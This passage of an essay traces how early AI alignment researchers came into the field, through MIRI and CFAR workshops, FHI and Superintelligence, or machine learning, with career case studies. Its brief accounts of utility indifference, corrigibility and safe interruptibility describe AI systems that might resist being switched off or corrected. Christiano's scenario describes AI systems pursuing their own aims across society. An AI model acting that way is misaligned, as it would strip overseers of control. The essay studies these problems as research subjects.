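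MIRI's announcements are also an imperfect guide to when researchers started. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) named three new full-time researchers: Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and Mihály Bárász. Critch had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, had traded shares at Jane Street Capital and had co-founded CFAR, so he had helped build part of the route into the field. Bárász, a former Google engineer who had attended MIRI's earliest workshops, was due to start that autumn. In December MIRI added that he had postponed his start until 2016, so the original announcement gives too early a date for him. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) attributed the hiring of Bárász and Garrabrant to a successful fundraiser and a summer of workshops.

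MIRI reported that by August 2016 the first Summer Fellows Program had produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. The organisers had planned to run the program only if they found at least fourteen good participants. If they kept to that, at most about a fifth of the first group had gone to work for MIRI a year later. MIRI did not report whether any of the others had found alignment work elsewhere.

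### CFAR's counts

Most of the figures on what happened to people after workshops come from CFAR. It depended on donations, which gave it a strong reason to want high numbers, but it was frank about the weaknesses of its figures.

The first systematic attempt was a survey of alumni, which CFAR (2017) published in a separate report that year. CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017, and roughly half of them did not answer. From the answers, staff identified 159 people who were now on a valuable path, much better than their previous one, and who had changed paths in significant part because of CFAR. Fifteen of these had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it. Another 28 had taken steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job in the field and had produced no relevant work. CFAR counted people who had already belonged to the effective altruism or rationalist communities at a higher rate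 (32%) than people who had not (14%).

CFAR then asked 29 of its most successful alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. It left out five because it did not seem to have affected them much, so the profiles cannot be used to estimate how often workshops mattered, though they are better evidence of when workshops mattered. Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles. All twelve knew about AI safety before their first CFAR workshop, and it was already a major focus for eight of them.

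The interviewers also tried to stop people from giving CFAR credit out of politeness. They asked what the person would be doing in a world without CFAR, so that the flattering answer was "something valuable anyway". LaVictoire had answered a similar question for the case studies. Looking back, he guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, and he did not trust the guess very far. If *p*₀ is the chance of joining without CFAR and *p*₁ the chance with it, then the probability that CFAR made the difference for someone who did join is

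(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

as long as CFAR never put off anybody who would otherwise have joined. For LaVictoire this gives (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or one half. Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without her workshop at somewhere between 10% and 50%. Garrabrant thought he would most likely have joined anyway, six months later. So each of them is one person whose career a workshop influenced, but on their own estimates the three together come to something like one additional researcher, and perhaps less.

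From February 2018, CFAR and MIRI also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops to recruit and train programmers. About half of the curriculum was on reasoning and half on alignment. The workshops accepted people with no previous interest in alignment, so they could introduce people to the field as well as lead to a job. MIRI (2019) told its donors that it held eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.

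CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019) reported that eight AIRCS graduates had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part. In December, CFAR (2019) counted twelve graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, three of whom had already left, and judged that the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" for nine of the twelve. The share rose from about half to three-quarters, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the December count included internships, set a lower standard for the workshops' influence, and relied on CFAR's judgement instead of the participants' own.

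### Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt

Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt both took part in LessWrong's discussions and trained in university computer science departments, so they could be counted under either route. Steinhardt went to Stanford for a doctorate in AI. While a student there, he said he had chosen the subject partly because of the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might at some point far surpass ours. His main reason was that AI seemed likely to transform the world whether or not that happened. Learning how researchers worked on AI greatly changed his beliefs about human-level machine intelligence. He had read many AI papers before he arrived, but graduate school still changed his views further. When he chose research problems, he gave some weight to safety but more to what seemed technically important.

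So at least part of Steinhardt's interest in advanced AI predated his doctorate. The ideas he brought to it may have come from LessWrong, but he did not name a source. He guessed that about a quarter of the AI graduate students he knew had heard of the site, but hardly any discussed it or MIRI. If that was even roughly typical, many machine learning researchers in the early 2010s had come across LessWrong without it affecting their work.

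Steinhardt did not share MIRI's approach either. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, often agreed that MIRI was making bad strategic choices. Three months later Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser himself, and MIRI (2014) published a summary. He thought MIRI might be struggling to reach other researchers less because its reasoning was long and unfamiliar than because of differences in culture and style. To interest people in AI safety, he would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems do and the growing number of autonomous systems that people rely on. A student who heard that argument could take up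 safety research without encountering the idea of an intelligence explosion, which had shaken Soares.

Steinhardt describes his doctoral research as an attempt to make machine learning reliable and easy for people to reason about. After finishing, he planned to spend time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before joining Berkeley's statistics faculty in autumn 2019. Of the four stages of entry, his training clearly falls within machine learning and his conviction partly does, but his first contact is unknown.

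Christiano trained in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. He joined OpenAI in 2017, and TIME describes him as one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. By September 2019 he was on OpenAI's safety team and a research associate at FHI. He also appears in MIRI's and CFAR's records as a speaker at a 2016 MIRI colloquium and a visiting researcher at the 2019 Summer Fellows Program. He attended both to present his own ideas.

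Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported several disagreements between Christiano and MIRI. For example, Christiano did not think the evidence then justified confident pessimism about AI, and he thought many theoretical problems would prove either solvable within a century or provably impossible. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained his concern by describing a society that has handed almost all of its work to AI systems with aims of their own. The systems would greatly outnumber people and would probably achieve those aims. Neither his reasons in 2021 nor his list of posts can show what first interested him years earlier. A researcher who disagrees with MIRI may still have first encountered the problem in Yudkowsky's essays.

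It is unclear from the evidence whether either man first encountered AI alignment through LessWrong or through computer science. Counting them under both would at least accurately reflect their training and the people they associated with.

### Whether most early researchers came this way

People often suggest that Yudkowsky's writing brought in much of the field. For example, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how AI safety drifted away from universities, says that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his work, including HPMOR, with shaping their decision to join. The article gives no count, and "many" need not mean most. The claim is also about researchers who are prominent today, who are not the same group as the researchers of 2019, and his work could have shaped their decision without being how they entered the field. Soares's and Turner's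 cases would both support the claim as stated.

CFAR's figures from December 2019 are the nearest thing to a count, and they are useful because they start with the researchers instead of the community. CFAR listed 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI, FHI and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop of some kind, and workshops seemed to have played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 careers (23%). The list is somewhat longer than the usual estimates of about fifty full-time researchers would suggest. CFAR did not say how it treated doctoral students and part-time researchers, and it called the category fuzzy.

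The 58% majority had attended a workshop, but had not necessarily entered the field through one. In 2016 CFAR ran a programme for machine learning researchers, and in 2018 or 2019 it held a workshop at FHI for members of the institute's new research scholars programme, who already had their places. Such people would count towards the 38 however they had come to alignment. By then the workshops had also become much more closely tied to the field. In the 2017 report only about one in nine of CFAR's programmes had any focus on AI safety, whereas in 2018 and 2019 about half of its workshop output went into recruiting and training people for technical safety research.

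The 15 is the more relevant figure for the claim, and it falls well short of a majority, which would be 34. It is a minimum, though, and covers only workshops, so it would leave out someone influenced by Yudkowsky but not CFAR, such as a reader of the Sequences who learned the mathematics alone and applied to DeepMind. The claim would be true only if the essays, the novel, the meetups or MIRI itself had brought in at least nineteen more researchers. That is possible, but nobody has identified them. By LaVictoire's kind of reckoning, though, fifteen careers that the workshops influenced to some degree might amount to seven or eight people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

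The main reason to doubt that this route supplied researchers evenly across the field comes from CFAR itself. In an appeal for donations, it wrote that its impact had "disproportionately benefited MIRI's research programs", and advised anyone who thought little of MIRI's research to think correspondingly less of CFAR's results. The AIRCS figures are consistent with this, since MIRI had hired six graduates of the workshops. If all six are among the twelve who took research posts or internships, half of those twelve went to an institute that probably employed less than a quarter of the 66 researchers. The design of the programmes also suggests a tilt towards MIRI, which paid for or co-ran them. Even in 2019, CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) promised the 31 attendees a grounding in MIRI's perspective on AI safety.

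Some AIRCS graduates went to FHI, OpenAI's alignment team or Ought rather than MIRI, and Krakovna and Kumar both ended up at DeepMind. If MIRI had no more than about fifteen researchers in 2019, then even if all of them had attended a workshop, so had 23 of the 51 or more researchers elsewhere. Workshop alumni were common at the laboratories and in the universities. CFAR did not publish how many of the fifteen careers it thought it had influenced were at MIRI, and the reply to the claim depends on that number.

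Attendance at the larger events is particularly weak evidence that someone entered the field through MIRI. A 2016 colloquium held by MIRI and FHI drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the opening talk, and the other speakers included professors from Oregon State, Cornell and Padua. MIRI had invited them because they were already established in AI.

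## Researchers who came through the Future of Humanity Institute and Superintelligence

FHI and *Superintelligence* reached different people, though people tend to treat them as a single route because Bostrom founded one and wrote the other. The institute employed or trained a few dozen researchers in Oxford, while the book had hundreds of thousands of readers, most of whom had no connection to the university. For example, William Saunders was an intern at FHI, and Alex Turner, whom the book convinced, was a doctoral student in Oregon.

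### The institute as an employer

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In its early years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's own researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the early researchers had to write what other academics would recognise as academic papers, and that outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed them. A self-taught writer like Yudkowsky would have had little chance of a job there.

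AI became a main subject at FHI around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. An FHI study group discussed the drafts. The institute also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

Armstrong had finished an Oxford doctorate in mathematics in 2006 and then held a fellowship in Vienna. From 2008 he worked on computational biochemistry at InhibOx, according to *Models of AI Safety*, the University of Saskatchewan's notice of a talk he gave. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, adds that he designed faster ways to compare molecules when screening for possible medicines. However, Sandberg also lists a 2010 FHI technical report by Armstrong, *Utility indifference*. The idea is to adjust an AI's goals so that it expects to do equally well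 whether or not a certain event happens. If the event is people switching it off, the AI has no reason to stop them. Armstrong's first alignment project therefore seems to have come before his first alignment job, while he, like Turner some years later, was still working on molecules.

The employment dates in the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, probably refer to particular contracts. It has Bostrom starting in October 2012, seven years after he founded the institute. It has Armstrong starting on 1 August 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* came out, which could mislead readers into thinking that the book brought him there.

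It is harder to tell how Owain Evans entered the field. His CV lists a 2010 talk at a cognitive science conference, *Learning Structured Preferences*, and teaching in 2013 at MIT, where he took his doctorate (Evans 2020). By then he knew people at FHI, since a photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at a seminar there with Bostrom in May 2012. In 2015 he and Andreas Stuhlmüller received $227,000 from the Future of Life Institute to study how a machine could infer human values. Oxford's case study lists him as staff from February 2017 to November 2019.

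The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes what he did with the grant. People act on false beliefs and don't stick to their plans, so a program that assumed they were perfectly rational would misread what they wanted. For example, it might conclude that someone who walked to a closed restaurant wanted the restaurant to be closed. Evans and his colleagues built such errors into their model of human choice, and found that it inferred much the same preferences as human observers did. He had been interested in inferring people's preferences since at least 2010, so his subject changed less than his reasons for studying it. His CV dates the steps in his career, but it doesn't show when alignment became one of those reasons or whether FHI had anything to do with it.

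Armstrong came to the same problem from mathematics. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains a result he had helped to prove, that an observer can't infer both what a person wants and how rational they are from behaviour alone. A chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. The observer has to assume something about one to learn the other, and Armstrong proposed to look for the missing information in people's own mental models, where they judge one outcome better than another. In 2012, neither geometry nor cognitive science would have led to a job on this question at an ordinary university department. FHI could offer one, so it helped with the last stage of entry even if it did nothing for the earlier ones.

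Lists of people connected with FHI are a poor guide to who entered the field through it. Eric Drexler joined in 2011, long after he became famous for his work on nanotechnology. In 2021, AXRP introduced Paul Christiano with five affiliations, including research associate at FHI, posts at Ought and Open Philanthropy, and a mathematics camp he had co-founded. A photograph of an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018 includes Jan Leike, who came from machine learning, and Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge.

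### Interns and research scholars

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Only some of them worked on alignment. The team that eventually became the largest studied AI governance, meaning how governments and companies should manage the technology. Others worked on biosecurity or moral philosophy. Among the interns, Saunders worked on alignment, while Leopold Aschenbrenner used economic models to study how growth affects the risk of human extinction. In 2017 Saunders wrote a paper with Evans and two others on having a person oversee a system while it learns by trial and error. His interview left unclear when he entered the field, but the paper shows he was doing alignment research by then.

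In 2018 the institute launched its Research Scholars Programme, which gave junior researchers two-year posts. Sandberg says FHI had plenty of applicants for its ordinary jobs but often found them too attached to narrow topics. In 80,000 Hours' *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, the programme's director described it as time for researchers to find out which question deserved several years of their lives, among colleagues who would point out mistakes. The programme was therefore meant for people who had not yet settled on a subject, and some of them would choose something other than alignment.

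FHI's Research Scholars Programme chose nine scholars from about 150 applicants for its first intake and ten from about 250 for its second. Its project manager gives the total of 19 in *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, written in 2020 as applications opened for a third intake. Ondrej Bajgar, who had worked at IBM, must have been one of the 19, because by about 2022 he had already spent two years at FHI and begun a doctorate. That very probably makes him an early researcher too.

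Ten research scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in the autumn of 2020, and eight of them let it publish their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. One was going to a research centre on emerging technology, another was going to a fellowship in AI ethics, and a third was continuing to help lead FHI's biotechnology research. FHI's doctoral scholarships, which also began in 2018, were just as mixed, with holders in law, zoology and clinical medicine as well as computer science. Even if half of the first 19 research scholars had taken up alignment, the programme would have supplied fewer than ten early researchers, and some of those would have been interested before they applied.

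FHI's training schemes expanded after the early period. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy granted about $1.6 million to hire future scholars, according to *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. That summer, 27 of about 300 applicants took part in a six-week remote fellowship. They ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that most had a mentor and a research project. People who remember FHI as training large numbers of newcomers may be thinking of these later years.

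### What the book did for its readers

By 2020, *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies and was available in 31 languages. According to Oxford's case study, dozens of people had publicly claimed that the book changed their view of AI risk. Fifty such people would be about one for every 5,000 copies sold. One wrote that it "makes me want to change fields and work on the control problem", the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine beneficial, but this doesn't show that the reader did change fields.

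The case study quotes no alignment researcher who credits the book. This is limited evidence about whether the book drew people into the field, because universities submit these case studies to show their influence outside academia. Oxford would have gained little by citing a student who read Bostrom and became an alignment researcher at another university.

Individual accounts show more clearly at what stage the book influenced people. The table groups the readers who have credited it by whether they had heard of AI risk before reading it. It includes some who came later or never did research.

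| Reader | Had heard of AI risk before? | What the book did | Alignment researcher by end of 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Yes, through HPMOR and the Sequences | Convinced him | Yes |
| Ethan Perez | Probably, through 80,000 Hours | Motivated his first major research internship | Undated |
| Stephen Casper | Unknown | Led him from biology to statistics and machine learning | Undated |
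| Scott Emmons | Unknown | Helped to convince him, with 80,000 Hours | Undated |
| Three people on an introductory safety course | Yes | Influenced them deeply | Probably not |
| Holden Karnofsky | Yes, from MIRI and others | Helped to convince him | No, a funder |

Six of these eight readers had heard of the problem before, or probably had, and none is known to have first learned of it from Bostrom. The Finnish data scientist who found the three course members had also first heard of AI risk elsewhere. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she recalls that she heard about it in her local effective altruism group, became anxious because it seemed weird, and told herself that she was not talented enough to work on it anyway. She read *Superintelligence* later, and it did not convince her. That these readers tended to hear of the problem before reading Bostrom is consistent with Open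 Philanthropy's finding that he introduced few people to these ideas but influenced many.

We might expect this because few people pick up a long academic book about machine superintelligence without having heard that the subject might matter. Readers need much less prior interest in the subject to start an essay or a Harry Potter story.

*Superintelligence* probably convinced researchers more often than it introduced them to the idea, but among people certainly at work by 2019, this claim rests on Turner. The evidence is also skewed towards conviction, because the interviewer of the eleven researchers reported which reading had mattered to their decision. Someone who first met the idea in Bostrom but decided years later would have had less reason to name him. Casper or Emmons could have first met the idea in the book, as some members of the general public did. The case study quotes a novelist,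 Jude Mace, who says her interest in superintelligence began after she read it.

Karnofsky's case may have mattered more to the field than any researcher's. Open Philanthropy, which he helped to found, committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI from 2015 to 2020, and he named *Superintelligence* among the things that had convinced him the risk was important. The book could therefore have helped fund the salaries of researchers who had not read it. FHI's income also rose after the book's success. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, more than five times what its main early funder, Oxford's Martin School, had provided between 2006 and 2014. Much of the grant remained unspent because the philosophy faculty restricted hiring.

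### How separate Bostrom was from LessWrong

FHI helped Yudkowsky find his readers by starting Overcoming Bias as a group blog in November 2006. It later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. Yudkowsky's essays began there, and Sandberg calls the blog "a seed" for LessWrong. When Nate Soares and Ramana Kumar read Yudkowsky in 2008, they were probably both reading Overcoming Bias. A coding scheme based strictly on institution would then have to count them as entering the field through FHI, though hardly anyone would describe their entry that way.

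In 1999, Bostrom published a paper that singled out the values of a superintelligent machine as the critical problem. Arbital's *Nick Bostrom*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, places this two years before Yudkowsky entered the field and adds that Yudkowsky has sometimes said Bostrom deserves the credit for inventing the Friendly AI concept. It calls the two men the field's co-founders. Bostrom was more interested than Yudkowsky in oracles, AI systems that would only answer questions, and in 2012 he, Armstrong and Sandberg published a paper on how to control and use one.

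After that the two sides were in regular contact. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI. In 2015 Armstrong, Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein co-wrote a paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Armstrong also wrote *Smarter Than Us*, a 2014 popular book about machine intelligence, at MIRI's request, according to *Stuart Armstrong*, his author page on the e-book service Everand. In 2019 he still described one branch of alignment as "what used to be called the friendly AI approach", using Yudkowsky's old name for it.

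Funding also connected the rationalists with Oxford. Evans's grant probably came out of the money that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, which had grown partly out of the LessWrong meetups in Boston. The rationalists, for their part, recommended Bostrom's book. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a page Yudkowsky wrote with others, calls it the original book-form introduction to the basics of the subject. A forum reader who wanted a longer treatment would naturally be sent to Bostrom's book.

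Casper, Emmons and Perez may have reached the field through Bostrom alone, meaning that they read *Superintelligence* without having read Yudkowsky or spent time among his readers. None of them mentions encountering LessWrong before the book. But all eleven people in that set of interviews knew effective altruists or rationalists by 2022, and the interviews don't show when these three first did. Turner did not come through Bostrom alone, since he had read the Sequences and thought he would have got stuck on Bostrom's vocabulary without them.

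There were also differences in substance, at least at the institute. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that much safety research was wrong to picture advanced AI as an agent with goals. He thought companies could instead build many separate services, each doing a limited task, and get most of the benefit with less of the danger. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both built their arguments around agents. Newcomers at FHI could therefore learn alignment from people who disagreed with MIRI and with *Superintelligence*, the director's own book.

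### What an Oxford book added

Doof Media's *Superintelligence manufacturing credibility* (2015), a commentator's essay, argues that Bostrom's credentials were decisive in getting AI risk taken seriously. Critics had been able to dismiss AI risk by citing Yudkowsky's background, whatever the merits of his arguments, because he had no degree and was well known for fan fiction. They could not do the same to Bostrom, an Oxford professor with an Oxford University Press book.

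This is plausible, especially for academics. The AI graduate students Jacob Steinhardt knew had sometimes heard of LessWrong but hardly ever discussed it. A university press book would have given them another chance to take the subject seriously. An earlier book by Bostrom might also have saved Soares some of the months he spent checking Yudkowsky's arguments, though Bostrom had worked so closely with Yudkowsky that he would not have been a fully independent check.

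Karnofsky comes closest to being someone whom *Superintelligence* persuaded after the rationalists had not. He criticised MIRI's strategy to Yudkowsky in 2013, and by 2016 the book had helped change his mind about AI risk. But the book was only one of his reasons, and his criticism of MIRI's strategy doesn't necessarily mean he had rejected MIRI's arguments.

The early researchers who have explained what moved them don't mention Bostrom's credentials. Turner credited the length of *Superintelligence*, which had kept him thinking about the problem, and Perez remembered an argument that superhuman AI was possible. Their silence is only weak evidence against the theory that Bostrom's Oxford affiliation made his argument more credible, because people may not notice that a famous university's name made them more patient with an argument, or may not like to admit it. The affiliation did not win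 over one data scientist, despite her background in machine learning.

FHI's researchers also tried to win over AI specialists by doing ordinary technical work. Sandberg says they began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly because people in AI doubted there was any real science in AI safety. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper on learning systems that people can safely interrupt. Orseau called the collaboration one of the first steps toward AI safety research. A machine learning researcher who read the paper could start on a technical problem without first accepting the argument of *Superintelligence*. A survey that asked about influential books would miss this way into the field.

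### The July 2014 limit

*Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, so it can't have drawn in researchers who were already working in the field. Armstrong had been at FHI for three years and Dewey for two. Justin Shovelain had followed the subject since about 2003, and Fallenstein had joined MIRI in March 2014. Soares had accepted MIRI's conclusions by July 2013 and joined its staff in spring 2014. Victoria Krakovna went to DeepMind after the book appeared, but she was already helping to set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

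*Superintelligence* could have influenced people close to FHI before it was published. In January 2011 the institute circulated an early manuscript at its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind was a speaker. A few dozen people could have read Bostrom's argument three and a half years before the book came out, and FHI's own study group discussed it throughout that time.

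*Superintelligence* could have brought in only those members of the 2019 field who started after it appeared in July 2014. If ten of the roughly fifty full-time researchers were already at work by then, the book could account for at most forty, or 80%. If twenty were, it could account for at most thirty, or 60%. The maximum falls further with every later recruit who had decided to join before the book appeared, as Krakovna probably had. Reaching it would also require everyone else who started after July 2014 to have read the book and been persuaded by it to join, including people who were by then watching neural networks improve from inside the laboratories.

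## Researchers who came from machine learning and academic AI

People who watched neural networks improve from inside a laboratory had a reason to worry about AI that owed nothing to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Their qualifications don't set them apart from other early researchers, because at least three patterns lead to the same degrees:

- An AI researcher becomes concerned through the research itself, perhaps because of a result, a supervisor or a colleague.
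- Someone trains in AI for other reasons and later meets the problem through LessWrong, effective altruism or Bostrom.
- Someone meets the problem in one of those places and then takes a doctorate in order to work on it.

Only some of these researchers became concerned about alignment through their machine learning research. The others learned their skills in machine learning, but their reason for applying them to alignment came from outside the field.

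### Shane Legg before DeepMind

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has led its technical safety team, became interested in very advanced AI before his doctorate. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview, he traces this interest to about 2001, when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He came to believe the book's claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He thought this growth would increase the value of algorithms that could use the extra computing power and data, so people would probably find such algorithms, and each success would attract more investment. By his reasoning, it should become possible during the 2020s to train a system on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big advances at that point. He still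 gives even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

According to TIME, Legg was a software engineer when he made this forecast, and he took it seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003. He may also have wanted to avoid office work. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, an old interview reposted on a fan wiki, he recalls learning from two and a half years as a database programmer that a regular office job was "totally and absolutely not for me".

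Legg told Patel that he had worried about safety since "well before DeepMind", but he did not name a cause. The old interview supports him on the timing, because he already listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests. He wanted to make a significant contribution to it, but thought the problem so tricky that he was "not expecting much". The interview is undated, but probably dates from 2008 or 2009. In it, Legg refers readers to his thesis and mentions an interest in cognitive bias in financial markets. TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, a speaker biography, says he spent a year at the Swiss Finance Institute before two years at University College London, where he met his co-founder Demis Hassabis in 2009.

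By then Legg also knew the Singularity Institute's circle. The Canadian Singularity Institute awarded him a research prize for his thesis. On Overcoming Bias, he told Yudkowsky that it was risky to solve friendliness first and build the machine afterwards. He thought anyone who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. In 2009 he suggested the institute act more like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and concentrate on making a design safe once one of the teams made serious progress. In 2011 he gave an interview on LessWrong.

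These contacts came too late to explain the forecast or the doctorate. Overcoming Bias only started in 2006, and Legg did not finish his thesis until 2008. The contacts could explain why he began to worry, if the worry came after he took up AI research. He might also have picked it up from earlier acquaintances. By 2002 he was already talking to people who took artificial general intelligence seriously. He came up with the term that year, and he and his former boss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then popularised it. He told Despres that he did not know much about extropians, an early transhumanist movement. That is slight evidence that he came from outside that world, though someone could read Yudkowsky without knowing much about extropians.

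Legg, who had read Kurzweil, therefore resembles people who took a doctorate because of something they had read. He was convinced that advanced AI was coming, but not necessarily that it would be hard to align. If he began to worry about alignment during his doctorate, he may have entered the field from within AI after all.

### What Marcus Hutter's students learned

Legg wrote his dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, a theorist who later moved to the Australian National University and supervised Jan Leike there. Hutter is known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. The agent starts with no description of its environment, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the actions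 that would bring the most reward on average. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but researchers can prove things about it.

Legg used related mathematics to define intelligence as the ability to do well in many different environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over environments μ, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect there. The scores depend on which computer one uses to measure the length of programs. Legg described this to Patel as an unresolved part of the problem. Leike ran into the same difficulty in his own thesis, where he showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its performance depends on the same choice.

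The formula does not account for whether the reward is good to pursue. An agent that collects paperclips very efficiently in environments that reward paperclips gets a high score. Hutter's students therefore spent years working with a formal version of the machine that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A student could easily have become worried about alignment this way without reading either author, and would then have entered the field through academic AI.

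Legg and Leike are not clear examples of this. Both were interested in human-level AI before they went to study with Hutter, and neither credits him with raising the question of safety. Leike told 80,000 Hours only that he had enjoyed working with Hutter and learned a lot from him. Judging by their accounts, Hutter gave them the mathematics, and his subject attracted people who were already thinking about human-level AI. Hutter followed them to DeepMind in 2019, when Legg recruited him.

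### Jan Leike's two accounts

In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike told Robert Wiblin how he came to work at DeepMind. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, finished a master's degree, and went to Australia for a doctorate in machine learning. He then spent about six months at FHI before joining DeepMind. His answer gives the impression that he was a machine learning researcher who took up safety at the end of his training.

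In the Future of Life Institute's interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike told Lucas Perry that he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, during his master's degree, when he was deciding what to do with his career and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He was working on software verification at the time, not AI. Then he came across AIXI, thought it was a great starting point, and did a doctorate to understand AGI from a theoretical perspective.

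Leike's two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different routes into the field. He listed his posts and degrees when Wiblin asked about his career, and told Perry, who asked about his interest, that it came before his doctorate. In the later interview, Leike also agreed with Perry's suggestion that he had gone to DeepMind after his doctorate, which omits his time at FHI.

It is unclear what Leike read in 2012. LessWrong is a reasonable guess, because people had been discussing the problem there for three years, but he could equally have found the blogs of AI researchers such as Legg. He certainly had contact with MIRI by the end of his doctorate. They worked together on a problem with AIXI, which assumes that a computer could simulate its environment. No computer could simulate AIXI itself, so AIXI cannot account for an environment that contains another AIXI. Leike and his collaborators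 devised a variant that can learn to predict other agents like itself.

Results in machine learning changed Leike's mind about which methods to use. When he began his doctorate in the early 2010s, nobody knew what AGI would look like, so he chose theory, which he hoped would be more timeless. Then DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo beat a leading Go player. Leike concluded that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, was promising. There was hardly any theory about why it worked, so his mathematical tools were of little use for studying it. He had gone to FHI to do more theory, but decided that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them.

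Leike could truthfully have said that he joined DeepMind because of deep learning, but that would not have explained why he cared about alignment, which he did before AlphaGo or DeepMind's Atari system existed. Others who name AlphaGo or the Atari results as a turning point may also be explaining why they took a job rather than why they cared about alignment. To find out, one would have to ask what they were worried about the year before.

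### Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei

Stuart Russell is a more plausible example of a researcher whose concern came from within AI. He was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written the standard AI textbook long before he worked on alignment. According to TIME, he spent the first half of his career advancing AI and then, about a decade before the magazine profiled him, became preoccupied with what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2013 an email from Human Rights Watch led him to campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which is a separate concern from alignment because such weapons can be terrible even when they do exactly what their owners want.

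A well-known story about Russell concerns what he thought AI should do instead. In *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, he is on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, on his way to choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurs to him that AI should be built to support human moments like this one. O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell*, an author biography, dates his visiting chair in Paris to 2012–2014. If the evening was early in 2014, he had the idea before *Superintelligence* came out that July, but it could also have been in December. Either way, the idea was an answer to the problem, so he must have been thinking about the problem already.

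These accounts of Russell's story come from journalists, so they deserve less weight than Legg's and Leike's own words. They also don't show what first made him ask the question. He joined Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014 as an AI expert, so by then he was in touch with people who studied threats to humanity's survival. He may have sought them out because he was already worried, or they may have approached him. Either way, he clearly did not study AI in order to work on alignment, and did not need a training programme to enter the field.

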